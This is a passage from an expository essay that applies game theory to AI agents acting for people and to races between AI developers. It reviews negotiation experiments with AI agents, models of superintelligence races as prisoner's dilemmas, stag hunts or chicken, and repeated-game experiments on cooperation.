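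This argument depends heavily on the assumption that rivals' agents stay fixed. Suppose B's agent knows nothing about A's instructions but adjusts to what A sold last time. When A sells 13, B's agent cuts back from 10 to 8.5, and A's profit rises from 91 to 110.5. A's agent then increases sales to 13.75, B's cuts back a little further, and they approach 14 and 8, as they would if B had read the contract. Fershtman and Judd expected human managers to learn one another's incentives through repeated play in much the same way. Dube also cites work by Kolumbus and Nisan in which people who delegate to learning agents can gain by misreporting to them. Secrecy thus protects firms less if their agents meet often and adapt quickly, as AI agents may well do.

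Whether a rival yields to an aggressive agent or matches it depends mainly on the contest. Firms deciding how much capacity to build may retreat from a rival that is sure to flood the market. But if one firm's agent cuts prices, its rivals will probably cut theirs too, so a loyal advisor should recommend a gentler agent. The same applies when states respond to aggressive military AI by building their own. Knowing that an agent is an AI is not enough to predict how a rival will respond, and a government that assumes its rival will yield could be badly wrong.

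### Experiments with AI agents that bargain for people

Recent experiments let people choose how AI agents bargain for them. They can show whether people benefit from giving their agents tough instructions, although bargaining over a price differs from the quantity and price competition in the models.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all used the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often. In negotiations over several issues, where the two sides could trade concessions, the warmer agents also earned more overall. But when negotiations ended in a deal, dominant agents claimed more and warm agents claimed less.

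This resembles the trade-off in Schelling's essay, where a bargainer who refuses to concede gets better terms but risks ending up with nothing. However, the participants chose their own instructions, so warm instructions may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected the results.

In the experimental marketplace of *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and who designed an agent often mattered more than the information or code that agents shared. People differed in their ability to instruct an agent to pursue their own objectives, which the paper calls "machine fluency". Someone who lacks this skill may accidentally appoint an agent with the wrong aims and get no strategic benefit from it.

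Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found less effect from tough instructions. The company recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had its Claude models trade their belongings for them. Some employees asked for a friendly negotiator, while others wanted one that would bargain hard and open with low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers with aggressive agents did get roughly $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given their agents.

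An asking price is also an instruction, and it is more like the limit that Schelling's board sets for its agent than a tone of voice is. The result therefore doesn't settle whether firm limits help the side that sets them, especially since people who asked for more may simply have owned better things. The market was also a friendly one among colleagues, and the set-up gave agents no way to prove to the other side that their instructions were fixed, which Schelling's tactic requires.

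The choice of model mattered more than the tone. In some runs, Anthropic randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. If these effects add up, the price rises by only 23 cents when both sides have Opus. Each side would still want to upgrade whatever the other did, as long as the better model cost less than it gained them on price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, so upgrading did more than shift money between buyer and seller.

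## The case that AI races are stag hunts or games of chicken

The argument that loyal advisors recommend defection assumes that each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. That may well be true of two firms competing for customers. Several recent papers argue that it may not be true of two developers racing to build *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities at nearly every cognitive task. The developer that finishes first might lose control of its system, and the resulting catastrophe would harm both developers. If that is likely enough, building is a bad idea even for a developer with no rival, and each would hold back if it were sure the other would too.

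Many people in the debate assume the opposite. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on AI reportedly influenced US policy circles, thought any arms control arrangement in a tight race would be "extremely unstable", because a country months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, another defender of racing, argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no guide because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence amounts to firing it. A country that holds back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

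*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher's post on the online forum LessWrong, answers both of them with a model small enough to check by hand.

### Three games from one set of payoffs

Suppose developers A and B each decide once whether to build, where building means defecting. Winning is worth 10, and losing to a rival whose system works as intended is worth −10. A catastrophe is worth −90 to both, and if neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters. These figures are illustrative, but they fit the post's assumptions and make a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good.

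Say the chance of catastrophe is 5%, however many developers build. If A builds alone, it expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, while B expects 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 90 = −14. If both build, winning and losing cancel out on average, so each expects 0.05 × (−90) = −4.5.

At 20%, a lone builder expects 8 − 18 = −10 and its rival −8 − 18 = −26. Two builders expect −18 each.

The risk could also depend on whether there is a race. A developer with no competition might take its time and keep the risk at 5%, while two competing developers might rush, cut corners, and raise it to 20%. A lone builder then gets 5 and its rival gets −14. If both build, each gets −18.

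| Chance of catastrophe | Both restrain (R) | Builds alone (T) | Restrains alone (S) | Both build (P) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every case | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% in every case | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Stag hunt |
| 5% for a lone builder, 20% in a race | 0 | 5 | −14 | −18 | Chicken |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A's loyal advisor recommends building, whatever it expects B to do. In the stag hunt, it recommends doing the same as B. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −10 by building, and if B builds, A gets −18 by building and −26 by holding back. In chicken, it recommends doing the opposite of B. If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 0 by holding back, and if B builds, A gets −14 by holding back and −18 by building. Each developer in a game of chicken would therefore like to convince the other that it is certain to build.

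The prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when building alone stops being worthwhile. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, a lone builder expects 10(1 − *q*) − 90*q* = 10 − 100*q*, which falls to zero at *q* = 10%. In general, the switching point is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from a catastrophe, here 10/(10 + 90). If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the game would switch at a 1% risk. Ash's 50% threshold would be right for someone who thought a catastrophe was exactly as bad as winning is good.

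The loss from coming second does not appear in this formula, because the formula compares building alone with nobody building. The post emphasizes this because the usual argument for racing is how terrible it would be to lose. But that loss still matters to an advisor who is unsure what the rival will do. At a 20% risk, A does better to restrain only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to restrain. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, A would need to be about 62% sure. Just past the switching point, at a 12% risk and with losing back at −10, the game is already a stag hunt, but A has to be 81% sure that B will restrain before restraint is the better choice.

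Truthful advice can favour restraint by correcting a mistake about the payoffs, as in the earlier example of a lawyer who discovers a liability. If both developers believe the risk is 5% when it is really 20%, truthful advisors would show them that neither wants to build alone, and they could settle on restraint if each trusted the other to do so. Correcting only one of them achieves nothing, because the other still builds.

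One commenter on the post replied that winning might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, since superintelligence could let a leader who would otherwise die of old age live more or less forever. If winning were worth 90, the switching point would be 50% after all. The post's author pointed out that the model also assumes only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and relaxing that assumption favors restraint. If both systems get finished and each has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk in a race is 36%, and two builders expect −32.4 each. A developer that restrains while its rival builds expects −26, so restraint becomes the dominant choice, and loyal advisors would recommend it whatever the rival does.

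### Unequal states, and what a pause gives up

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to two states of unequal strength. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses to work on safety and wins has none. A state that pauses can still get superintelligence first, though less often if its rival is racing.

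The paper illustrates two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, its formulas give a state that pauses while an evenly matched rival races about an 18% chance of winning a winner-takes-all contest, down from 50%. Each state's best choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely. If a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each wants to pause if the other does, as in a stag hunt, and they call this Trust. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. With more uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed, the thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 2.2.

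In the fourth world, Subversion, one state is well ahead. Suppose it would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. If the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning, the leader does best to pause when the laggard races, and the laggard does best to race when the leader pauses. Two loyal advisors with the same facts would then give opposite advice. The outcome resembles chicken, except that the states' relative strength determines which one pauses.

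The 15% figure comes from surveys in which experts' estimates varied widely, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about it. They also treat the harm a catastrophe would cause as a fact known to both states, whereas each state acts on its own belief about that harm. To show that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes founded after it. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 to 2025. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that President Trump has more recently proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

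Another argument that an AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma is that winning is worth less than it seems. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply this argument to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best humans at all cognitive work. They argue that winning may not bring the dominance over everyone else that advocates of racing expect. A rival that is falling behind could steal the leading system, sabotage the project or bomb its data centres, and a leader in a hurry might lose control of the technology.

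Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs as the racers see them, which form a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone brings 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. After accounting for the dangers of racing and doubts about the prize, they lower the payoff from racing alone to 3 and from mutual racing to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing and restraint now both bring 3 if the rival restrains, but if the rival races, racing still brings 1 and restraint 0. A loyal advisor with the slightest doubt about the rival would therefore still recommend racing. Restraint becomes the better response to a restrained rival only if something breaks the tie, and they do argue that cooperation would bring substantial benefits of its own. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to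 race regardless, because they find that assumption unrealistic.

In two RAND studies, the answer also depends on the size of the shared risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The countries are likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding new superweapons or the possibility of a preemptive strike worsens the dilemma, and conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes risks that threaten both countries.

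### Racing and pacing when each can see the other

A developer can speed up, slow down or stop, and then change its mind, rather than choosing once whether to build. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero to some maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction of that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. *Racing* means going at full speed. *Pacing* means, roughly, that the firms keep level with safety research, and that a leader that has got too far ahead may pause.

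The result depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety:

- If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If the risk is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

The middle case resembles a stag hunt, since both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone.

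A worked example shows why the low-risk case is not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at twice the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety. With the discount rate from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 disasters per unit of time. At a risk of 0.9, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing forever about 0.34, both relative to current profit. At a risk of 0.4, pacing is still worth 0.40 but racing is worth 0.42, so the firms race because both earn more that way. The model's firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so their customers and neighbours may still prefer that they pace.

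If the firms start level, they can keep to a safe pace whenever both prefer that to racing. Neither is tempted to defect alone, because its rival would immediately see it speed up and could do the same.

Firms are tempted to race again if they can do it in secret. AI companies usually have systems in-house that they have not yet released, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress becomes visible only after a delay. A firm can then race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival never closes. In the example with a risk of 0.9, racing against a rival that takes very long to notice is worth nearly 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pacing. Pacing can be sustained there only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time. (In one unit, a firm at full speed would increase its profit sevenfold if its rival stood still.) Pacing can be sustained with any delay if the risk is above the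 upper cutoff, and cannot be sustained at all if the risk is below the lower one.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Faster safety research also helps, because firms then give up less growth to keep pace with it. If safety advanced at 80% of the maximum speed, the cutoffs in the example would drop to 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms could sustain pacing even at a risk of 0.4, where they previously raced.

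### If the rival will build anyway

The argument against the stag hunt interpretation starts from a point that gets little attention in that interpretation. In the 10, −10, −90 model, if B is going to build, A faces the same 20% chance of catastrophe whatever it does. The expected loss of 18 from catastrophe is therefore included in both of A's payoffs, −18 and −26, and A's choice depends only on the prospect of winning or losing. The advice would be the same if the catastrophe were a hundred times worse.

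*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the AGI race around this cancellation. The first player to deploy AGI pays a cost and wins a prize if the system is safe, while the other gets little or nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same ruin. A player deploys once leading is better than following, and the size of the ruin doesn't affect the comparison because it is part of both payoffs.

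Suppose deployment has a cost of 1 and an 80% chance of being safe, both players lose 90 if it is unsafe, and only the leader can win the prize. The leader then does better than the follower if the prize is above 1.25, but expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is above 23.75. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy although they expect to lose by it. At a prize of 10, for instance, the leader expects −11 and deploys because the follower expects −18. If the loss from unsafe deployment doubles to 180, the upper limit rises to 46.25 while the lower one stays at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region instead of deterring anyone. Tan argues that nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that refrains from a first strike can avoid the war altogether.

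Tan adds that developers have a further reason to go first if they consider themselves more careful than their rivals. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the catastrophe. It also appears in the 10, −10, −90 model if each developer thinks that its own system carries a 5% risk and the other's 20%. Each then expects 5 from building alone, −26 from letting the other build alone, and −10.5 from a race. Both believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both build. If each had also put its own risk at 20%, they would have been in a stag hunt. A loyal advisor could therefore help its principal by questioning the flattering 5% estimate.

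Tan's algebra is sound, but it compares leading only with following, not with a world in which nobody deploys. At a prize of 10, both players would much prefer that world's payoff of 0 to −11. Tan deliberately leaves this option out. He accepts that mutual restraint can be stable in the model of Abraham and colleagues, which describes countries before a race begins, but argues that once a race is under way, the rival will accelerate by default. That claim is the main point in dispute. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also in the middle of a race, yet they can sustain a slower pace because they advance gradually, watch each other and can resume at any time. Tan's players face a single irreversible deployment that decides the outcome. His model is the better guide if progress ends in a sudden leap that rivals cannot see coming.

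His own remedies change the payoffs. A large enough liability for unsafe deployment would eliminate the suicide region, and so would sharing the prize. If the loser were guaranteed half of it, going first would bring no advantage.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". But in the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off.

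### What developers say about pausing

Some developers say they would rather slow down. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, both said they would favour a pause if everyone paused. In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 people signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

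These statements don't show that the developers are in a stag hunt, because a wish that everyone would pause implies only a preference for mutual restraint over a mutual race. In the 10, −10, −90 model, developers have that preference in all three games, since 0 is better than both −4.5 and −18. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely wish for a pause and still build if its rivals stopped. A stag hunt differs in that a developer would hold back even when it could get ahead by building alone.

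Promises to pause if the others do may not give players enough assurance to restrain themselves. Robert Aumann explained why in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). His example is a stag hunt in which each player gets 9 if both restrain and 7 if both defect. If only one restrains, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Restraint is risky because it has the higher expected payoff only if a player is more than 87.5% sure that the other will restrain too.

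Suppose B promises A that it will show restraint. B wants A to believe the promise whether or not B means it, because A's restraint raises B's payoff from 0 to 9 if B also restrains, and from 7 to 8 if B defects. B would make the promise either way, so A learns nothing from hearing it, even though both players would keep their promises if they trusted each other.

The same problem arises in each of the three AI games, because a developer that intends to build always gains if its rival holds back. It gets 5 instead of −4.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, −10 instead of −18 in the stag hunt, and 5 instead of −18 in chicken. We would therefore expect developers in any of these games to support a pause publicly, even those that intend to build. Aumann's argument does not show that Hassabis or Amodei is insincere. Some people keep their word for its own sake, and a company that broke a public promise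 might lose staff or customers, or be penalized by a regulator. Those consequences would make the promise informative only if they were large compared with the prize.

Developers' estimates of the danger are not much more revealing, because the switching point concerns the risk from a developer's own system when that developer builds alone. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switching point is 10%, and according to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. But someone who expects a 10% chance of disaster from the industry as a whole may put the risk from their own company much lower, and Tan's saviour premium then applies.

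Companies keep building while they warn of disaster, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a developer builds if it expects its rivals to build. Requests for binding rules are just as ambiguous. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support regulation because shared rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, but a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also have that motive.

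Better evidence would come from what a developer does after confirming that its rivals have slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken, it would speed up unless someone could punish it, while in a stag hunt it would stay slow even without that threat. Outsiders would need to see the work inside companies, since a developer could stop releasing products but continue building in private. A company that let outsiders monitor its unreleased systems before its rivals did the same would also give some evidence of its intentions, because it would be giving up the chance of a secret lead. To tell chicken from a prisoner's dilemma, researchers would need to know how much a race adds to the danger. If the risk is 5% when one developer builds alone, the game becomes chicken when the risk in a race exceeds about 16%.

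A state's spending and secrecy may be better evidence of its intentions than its leaders' speeches. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote that earlier paper, still judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That could be because China prefers mutual restraint, or because its leaders doubt that superintelligence is close or that they could reach it first. Either doubt could disappear as the technology improves.

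## The case that repeated dealings make restraint the loyal advice

Firms in the same market usually meet more than once. If firm A hands over its decisions this quarter, firm B can respond next quarter, and a loyal advisor to A has to count the cost of that response. Restraint can then be the best advice for A alone, even though each quarter on its own is a prisoner's dilemma.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

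This possibility came up in the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. In January 1950, Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the RAND mathematician John Williams play the game a hundred times in a row. The payoffs favoured Williams. If both players restrained, Alchian won half a cent and Williams one cent, and if both defected, Alchian won nothing and Williams half a cent. Alchian won one cent for defecting alone and Williams won two, and whoever restrained alone lost a cent.

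If both had defected throughout, as equilibrium theory predicts, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. Constant restraint would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 and 65 cents, as Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian chose restraint 68 times and Williams 78 times, which, given their earnings, means that both chose it in 60 rounds. Williams was the first to show restraint. Alchian followed but still defected now and then because he resented his smaller share. Williams, who called him "a shady character" in his notes, would defect in the next round to punish him. Both showed restraint from round 83 to round 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both did in round 100.

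Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against equilibrium theory, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement it. John Nash, who had devised the equilibrium, disagreed, saying that the players were playing one long game, in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. He accepted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium, but pointed out that the players would be "very nearly at equilibrium" if each showed restraint until the other defected, and always defected after that. In a game with no fixed end, or an endless one in which later payoffs count for less, these strategies would be an exact equilibrium.

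Nash thought a hundred rounds was long enough for play to look much like this, with a few defections to test the opponent and "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". He expected very different results if players kept changing partners and didn't learn anyone's choices until the end, because they couldn't react to one another.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Game theorists now call Nash's rule the *grim trigger*. Suppose B follows it. A's advisor can then compare two streams of payoffs:

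| | This round | Next round | Every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps restraining** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **A defects now** | 112 | 72 | 72 |

Defecting gains A 12 at once and costs it 28 in every later round. How much the later rounds matter depends on A's *discount factor* δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that A puts on the next round relative to this one, including the chance that there is a next round. The next round counts δ, the one after it δ², and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as defecting if 12 ≤ 28δ/(1 − δ), or in general if

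δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example this is 12/40, or 0.30. Even a firm that cared only about the next few quarters would probably pass that test.

B's threat is believable because, once both firms expect permanent defection, neither gains by returning to restraint alone. But the threat is harsher than it needs to be, and after a few bad quarters both firms would want to start over. Under a milder rule, both defect for one round after any defection and then return to restraint. A firm that defects then gains 12 but loses 28 in the next round, so the rule deters defection if δ is at least 12/28, or about 0.43.

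In either case, A's advisor is still reporting a best response, but now it is a policy for the whole relationship. The advisor recommends that A show restraint for as long as B does.

### Good and bad equilibria

Under the folk theorem for repeated games, almost any pattern of play can last as an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than it could secure alone. In the two-firm example, a firm can secure 72 by always defecting, so permanent restraint at 100 each qualifies. So does an arrangement in which A defects every fourth round while B always restrains. A then averages 103 and B averages 91, which B may accept because the alternative is 72. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are.

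The theorem does not tell an advisor which of these equilibria the rival expects. Suppose each firm either follows the grim trigger or always defects, and the discount factor is 0.5. A's average payoff per round, with later rounds weighted accordingly, is:

| | B follows the grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the grim trigger** | 100 | 68 |
| **A always defects** | 92 | 72 |

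This is a stag hunt. A does better with the grim trigger if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that B is following it too, and at a discount factor of 0.9 a 3% chance is enough. News about B therefore matters a great deal, though it could not change the advice in a single round. If A wrongly believes that B will defect whatever happens, an advisor that can show otherwise may raise both firms' payoffs from 72 to 100. A promise from B would be much weaker evidence, for the reason Aumann gave.

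### If one defection brings a lasting lead

AI might weaken this argument by making the first defection worth much more. Suppose a firm or state that defects for one round gains a lasting lead in AI, which raises T from 112 to 200. The required discount factor is then 100/128, or 0.78. One round of retaliation no longer deters defection, because the loss of 28 is smaller than the gain of 100. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment would have to last five rounds.

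(If S stayed at 64, the players could do better than mutual restraint by taking turns to defect, for an average of 132 each. But a player that has fallen permanently behind cannot take its turn, and its payoff would probably be well below 64.)

A "round" lasts from a defection until the rival responds. If the players earn their payoffs continuously, they discount future gains at a combined yearly rate *r*, the sum of ordinary impatience and the yearly risk that the contest will end. If the rival takes *L* years to notice a defection and respond, the discount factor is e^(−*rL*). A threshold of 0.30 then requires *rL* to stay below about 1.20, and a threshold of 0.78 requires it to stay below about 0.25.

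| Combined yearly rate | Longest workable lag if T = 112 | Longest workable lag if T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 2.4 years | 6 months |
| 200% | 7 months | 6 weeks |

A rate of 200% describes players who care about the future almost as much as the present but expect the contest to end in about six months.

### Why a decisive lead works like a last round

Alchian and Williams knew that round 100 would be their last. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players should defect in it. But if both will defect in round 100 whatever happens, restraint in round 99 earns nothing later, so they should defect then as well. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and all the way back to the first round. Game theorists call this *backward induction*, and it applies even to patient players. Real players often show restraint anyway, partly because few of them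 reason that far back. If there is always some chance of another round, the argument fails because no round is certain to be the last.

A decisive lead can have the same effect as a known last round, because retaliation deters only if it still hurts. Suppose a defection has a probability *w* of putting A so far ahead that nothing B does afterwards makes a difference. A then keeps earning 112 in every round, and otherwise it drops to 72 as before. Restraint is now the better policy only if

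δ(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.30.

The chance that retaliation will fail therefore has the same effect as a chance that there will be no next round. If *w* is 50%, the discount factor has to be at least 0.60 for restraint to be the loyal advice. If *w* is above 70%, a loyal advisor will recommend defecting even to a principal who cares about the distant future as much as about today.

Restraint also depends on whether the players can predict the decisive step. If both sides know which generation of AI systems will settle the contest, each expects the other to defect at that point. Restraint in the generation before then protects no future cooperation, so both sides defect there too, and the agreement unravels back to the start. If nobody can tell which step will be decisive, restraint can survive as long as each step has only a small chance of being the last. Advisors that became very good at forecasting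 the decisive step could therefore make restraint harder to sustain.

### Faster monitoring and faster responses

The main reply to this worry is that AI may also speed up responses. The condition depends on *r* multiplied by *L*, so a shorter *L* can offset a higher *r*. If faster progress raises the combined yearly rate from 50% to 200%, restraint is as stable as before provided rivals notice and respond four times as fast.

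Airlines may have shown this effect in the early 1990s, when a computer system let them monitor and match one another's fares quickly. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped them keep prices high, at a cost to consumers of up to $2 billion. Friedman and Oprea (2012) begin *A Continuous Dilemma* with this case and then test the idea in the laboratory. They paired students anonymously for 60 seconds at a time. In some sessions the students could switch between restraint and defection at any moment, and each saw the other's switch almost at once. In others they played eight rounds in the same 60 seconds, or just one. Mutual restraint paid 10 and restraining alone paid 0, while T and P varied. The table gives the median share of the time that pairs spent in mutual restraint, once they had some experience:

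| Payoffs | Continuous play | Eight rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 14, P = 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| T = 18, P = 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| T = 14, P = 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 18, P = 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

In continuous play, the typical pair reached mutual restraint within five seconds and kept it up until the last few seconds. The median response to a defection took 0.62 seconds, about 1% of the game. When a player defected before the last ten seconds, the pair eventually returned to restraint in 85% of cases, so most players were far more forgiving than the grim trigger. In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of rounds from 2 to 60. Restraint never became established with two or four rounds, but with 60 it was nearly as common as in continuous play.

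The 60-second limit was common knowledge, so backward induction should have ruled out restraint here too. The paper's explanation is that players lose very little by waiting when they can respond quickly. The same reasoning applies to the two firms if both know their contest will last one year. A would do best to defect just before B does. If A instead restrains until B defects and then responds, it forgoes an extra 12 a year for one lag and earns 8 a year less than it could have for another, so it loses 20 times the lag in years. With a lag of 1% of the year, that is 0.2 out of a total of about 100. A would lose nearly 14 by defecting half a year too early.

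A player who doesn't mind losing 0.2, or doesn't know when the rival will defect, therefore has good reason to wait. But loyal advisors that know exactly how the other will reason would each still recommend defecting slightly before the other, however small the gain, and backward induction would then rule out cooperation from the start. Fast responses help such advisors only if the contest has no known end.

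Nor could anyone in the experiment win a lasting lead. A few players tried "blitzing", which meant defecting and switching back before the other could react, but each attempt earned only a fraction of a cent. A developer, by contrast, might keep a lead for years after a short unobserved sprint. Suppose the sprint brings a one-off gain, then the rival responds immediately and both earn 72 a year instead of 100. Restraint is then better only if the gain is below 28/*r*, where *r* is the combined rate. That limit is 56 at a rate of 50% and 14 at 200%. A faster response cannot help here, because the rival already responds immediately.

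### Games with no known end

To study games without a known last round, experimenters let a computer decide at random after each round whether a pair will play another. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; journal version 2018) pooled 15 papers on repeated and one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, in which 2,415 participants made about 157,000 choices.

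The discount threshold mattered, especially for experienced players. In their first game, 51% of participants began with restraint if the chance of another round was high enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, and 34% did so if it was not. By their seventh game, against new opponents, the figures were 49% and 14%. For a game with payoffs fairly close to those of the two firms, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that by the fifteenth game 20% of players would begin with restraint if the chance of another round was about 10%, 50% if it was 50%, and 81% if it was about 90%.

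In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people showed more restraint in games that could always continue than in games of the same expected length with a known end, so they were not responding to the length of the future alone.

But people often defected even when the chance of another round was above the threshold. In one experiment, very few people showed restraint when that chance was 75%, although the threshold was only 50%. A player who showed restraint alone in that experiment lost eight times what mutual restraint gained over mutual defection. The same ratio would give the two firms an S of −152.

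The threshold leaves out S because it assumes that A is certain B will follow the grim trigger. A stricter test is whether A would still restrain if it thought B equally likely to follow the grim trigger or always defect. To pass, the discount factor must be at least (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.42 in the running example. By the seventh game, 56% of participants began with restraint where the experiment passed this test and 16% where it did not. If one side's lasting lead is the other's lasting loss, so that T is 200 and S is 0, the two firms would need a discount factor of 0.86 to pass, rather than the 0.78 set by the basic threshold.

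Participants did use conditional restraint. Three simple strategies accounted for most of the play in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which the survey gives estimates: constant defection, the grim trigger, and *tit for tat*, which starts with restraint and then copies the rival's previous choice. Participants were also 12 percentage points more likely to begin a game with restraint if their last opponent had begun that way. This suggests that truthful information about how others play could tip a group towards restraint, or away from it if most of them defect.

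### What would decide the matter for AI

These experiments cannot show whether AI developers are closer to T = 112 or T = 200, because the experimenters fixed the payoffs and reset them after every round. The answer depends largely on what happens to a lead once rivals respond. If followers can catch up within months by copying published methods or hiring the leader's staff, a defection brings only a temporary gain, and the ordinary threat of retaliation may be enough to deter it. If the leading system speeds up the development of its own successor, the gap could widen, and both T and *w* would be high. Records of how quickly followers have matched each advance would help distinguish these cases, especially if they covered unreleased systems. However, they would be a poor guide if AI systems later took over most of the research.

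The response lag is the time a rival takes to detect a sprint plus the time it then takes to respond. Inspectors inside the companies might cut detection from months to days. Early warning would achieve much less if the response were still slow, as it could be if the rival had to build data centres before it could speed up. A rival with spare computing power could respond faster, and so could one that could cut off the leader's supply of chips.

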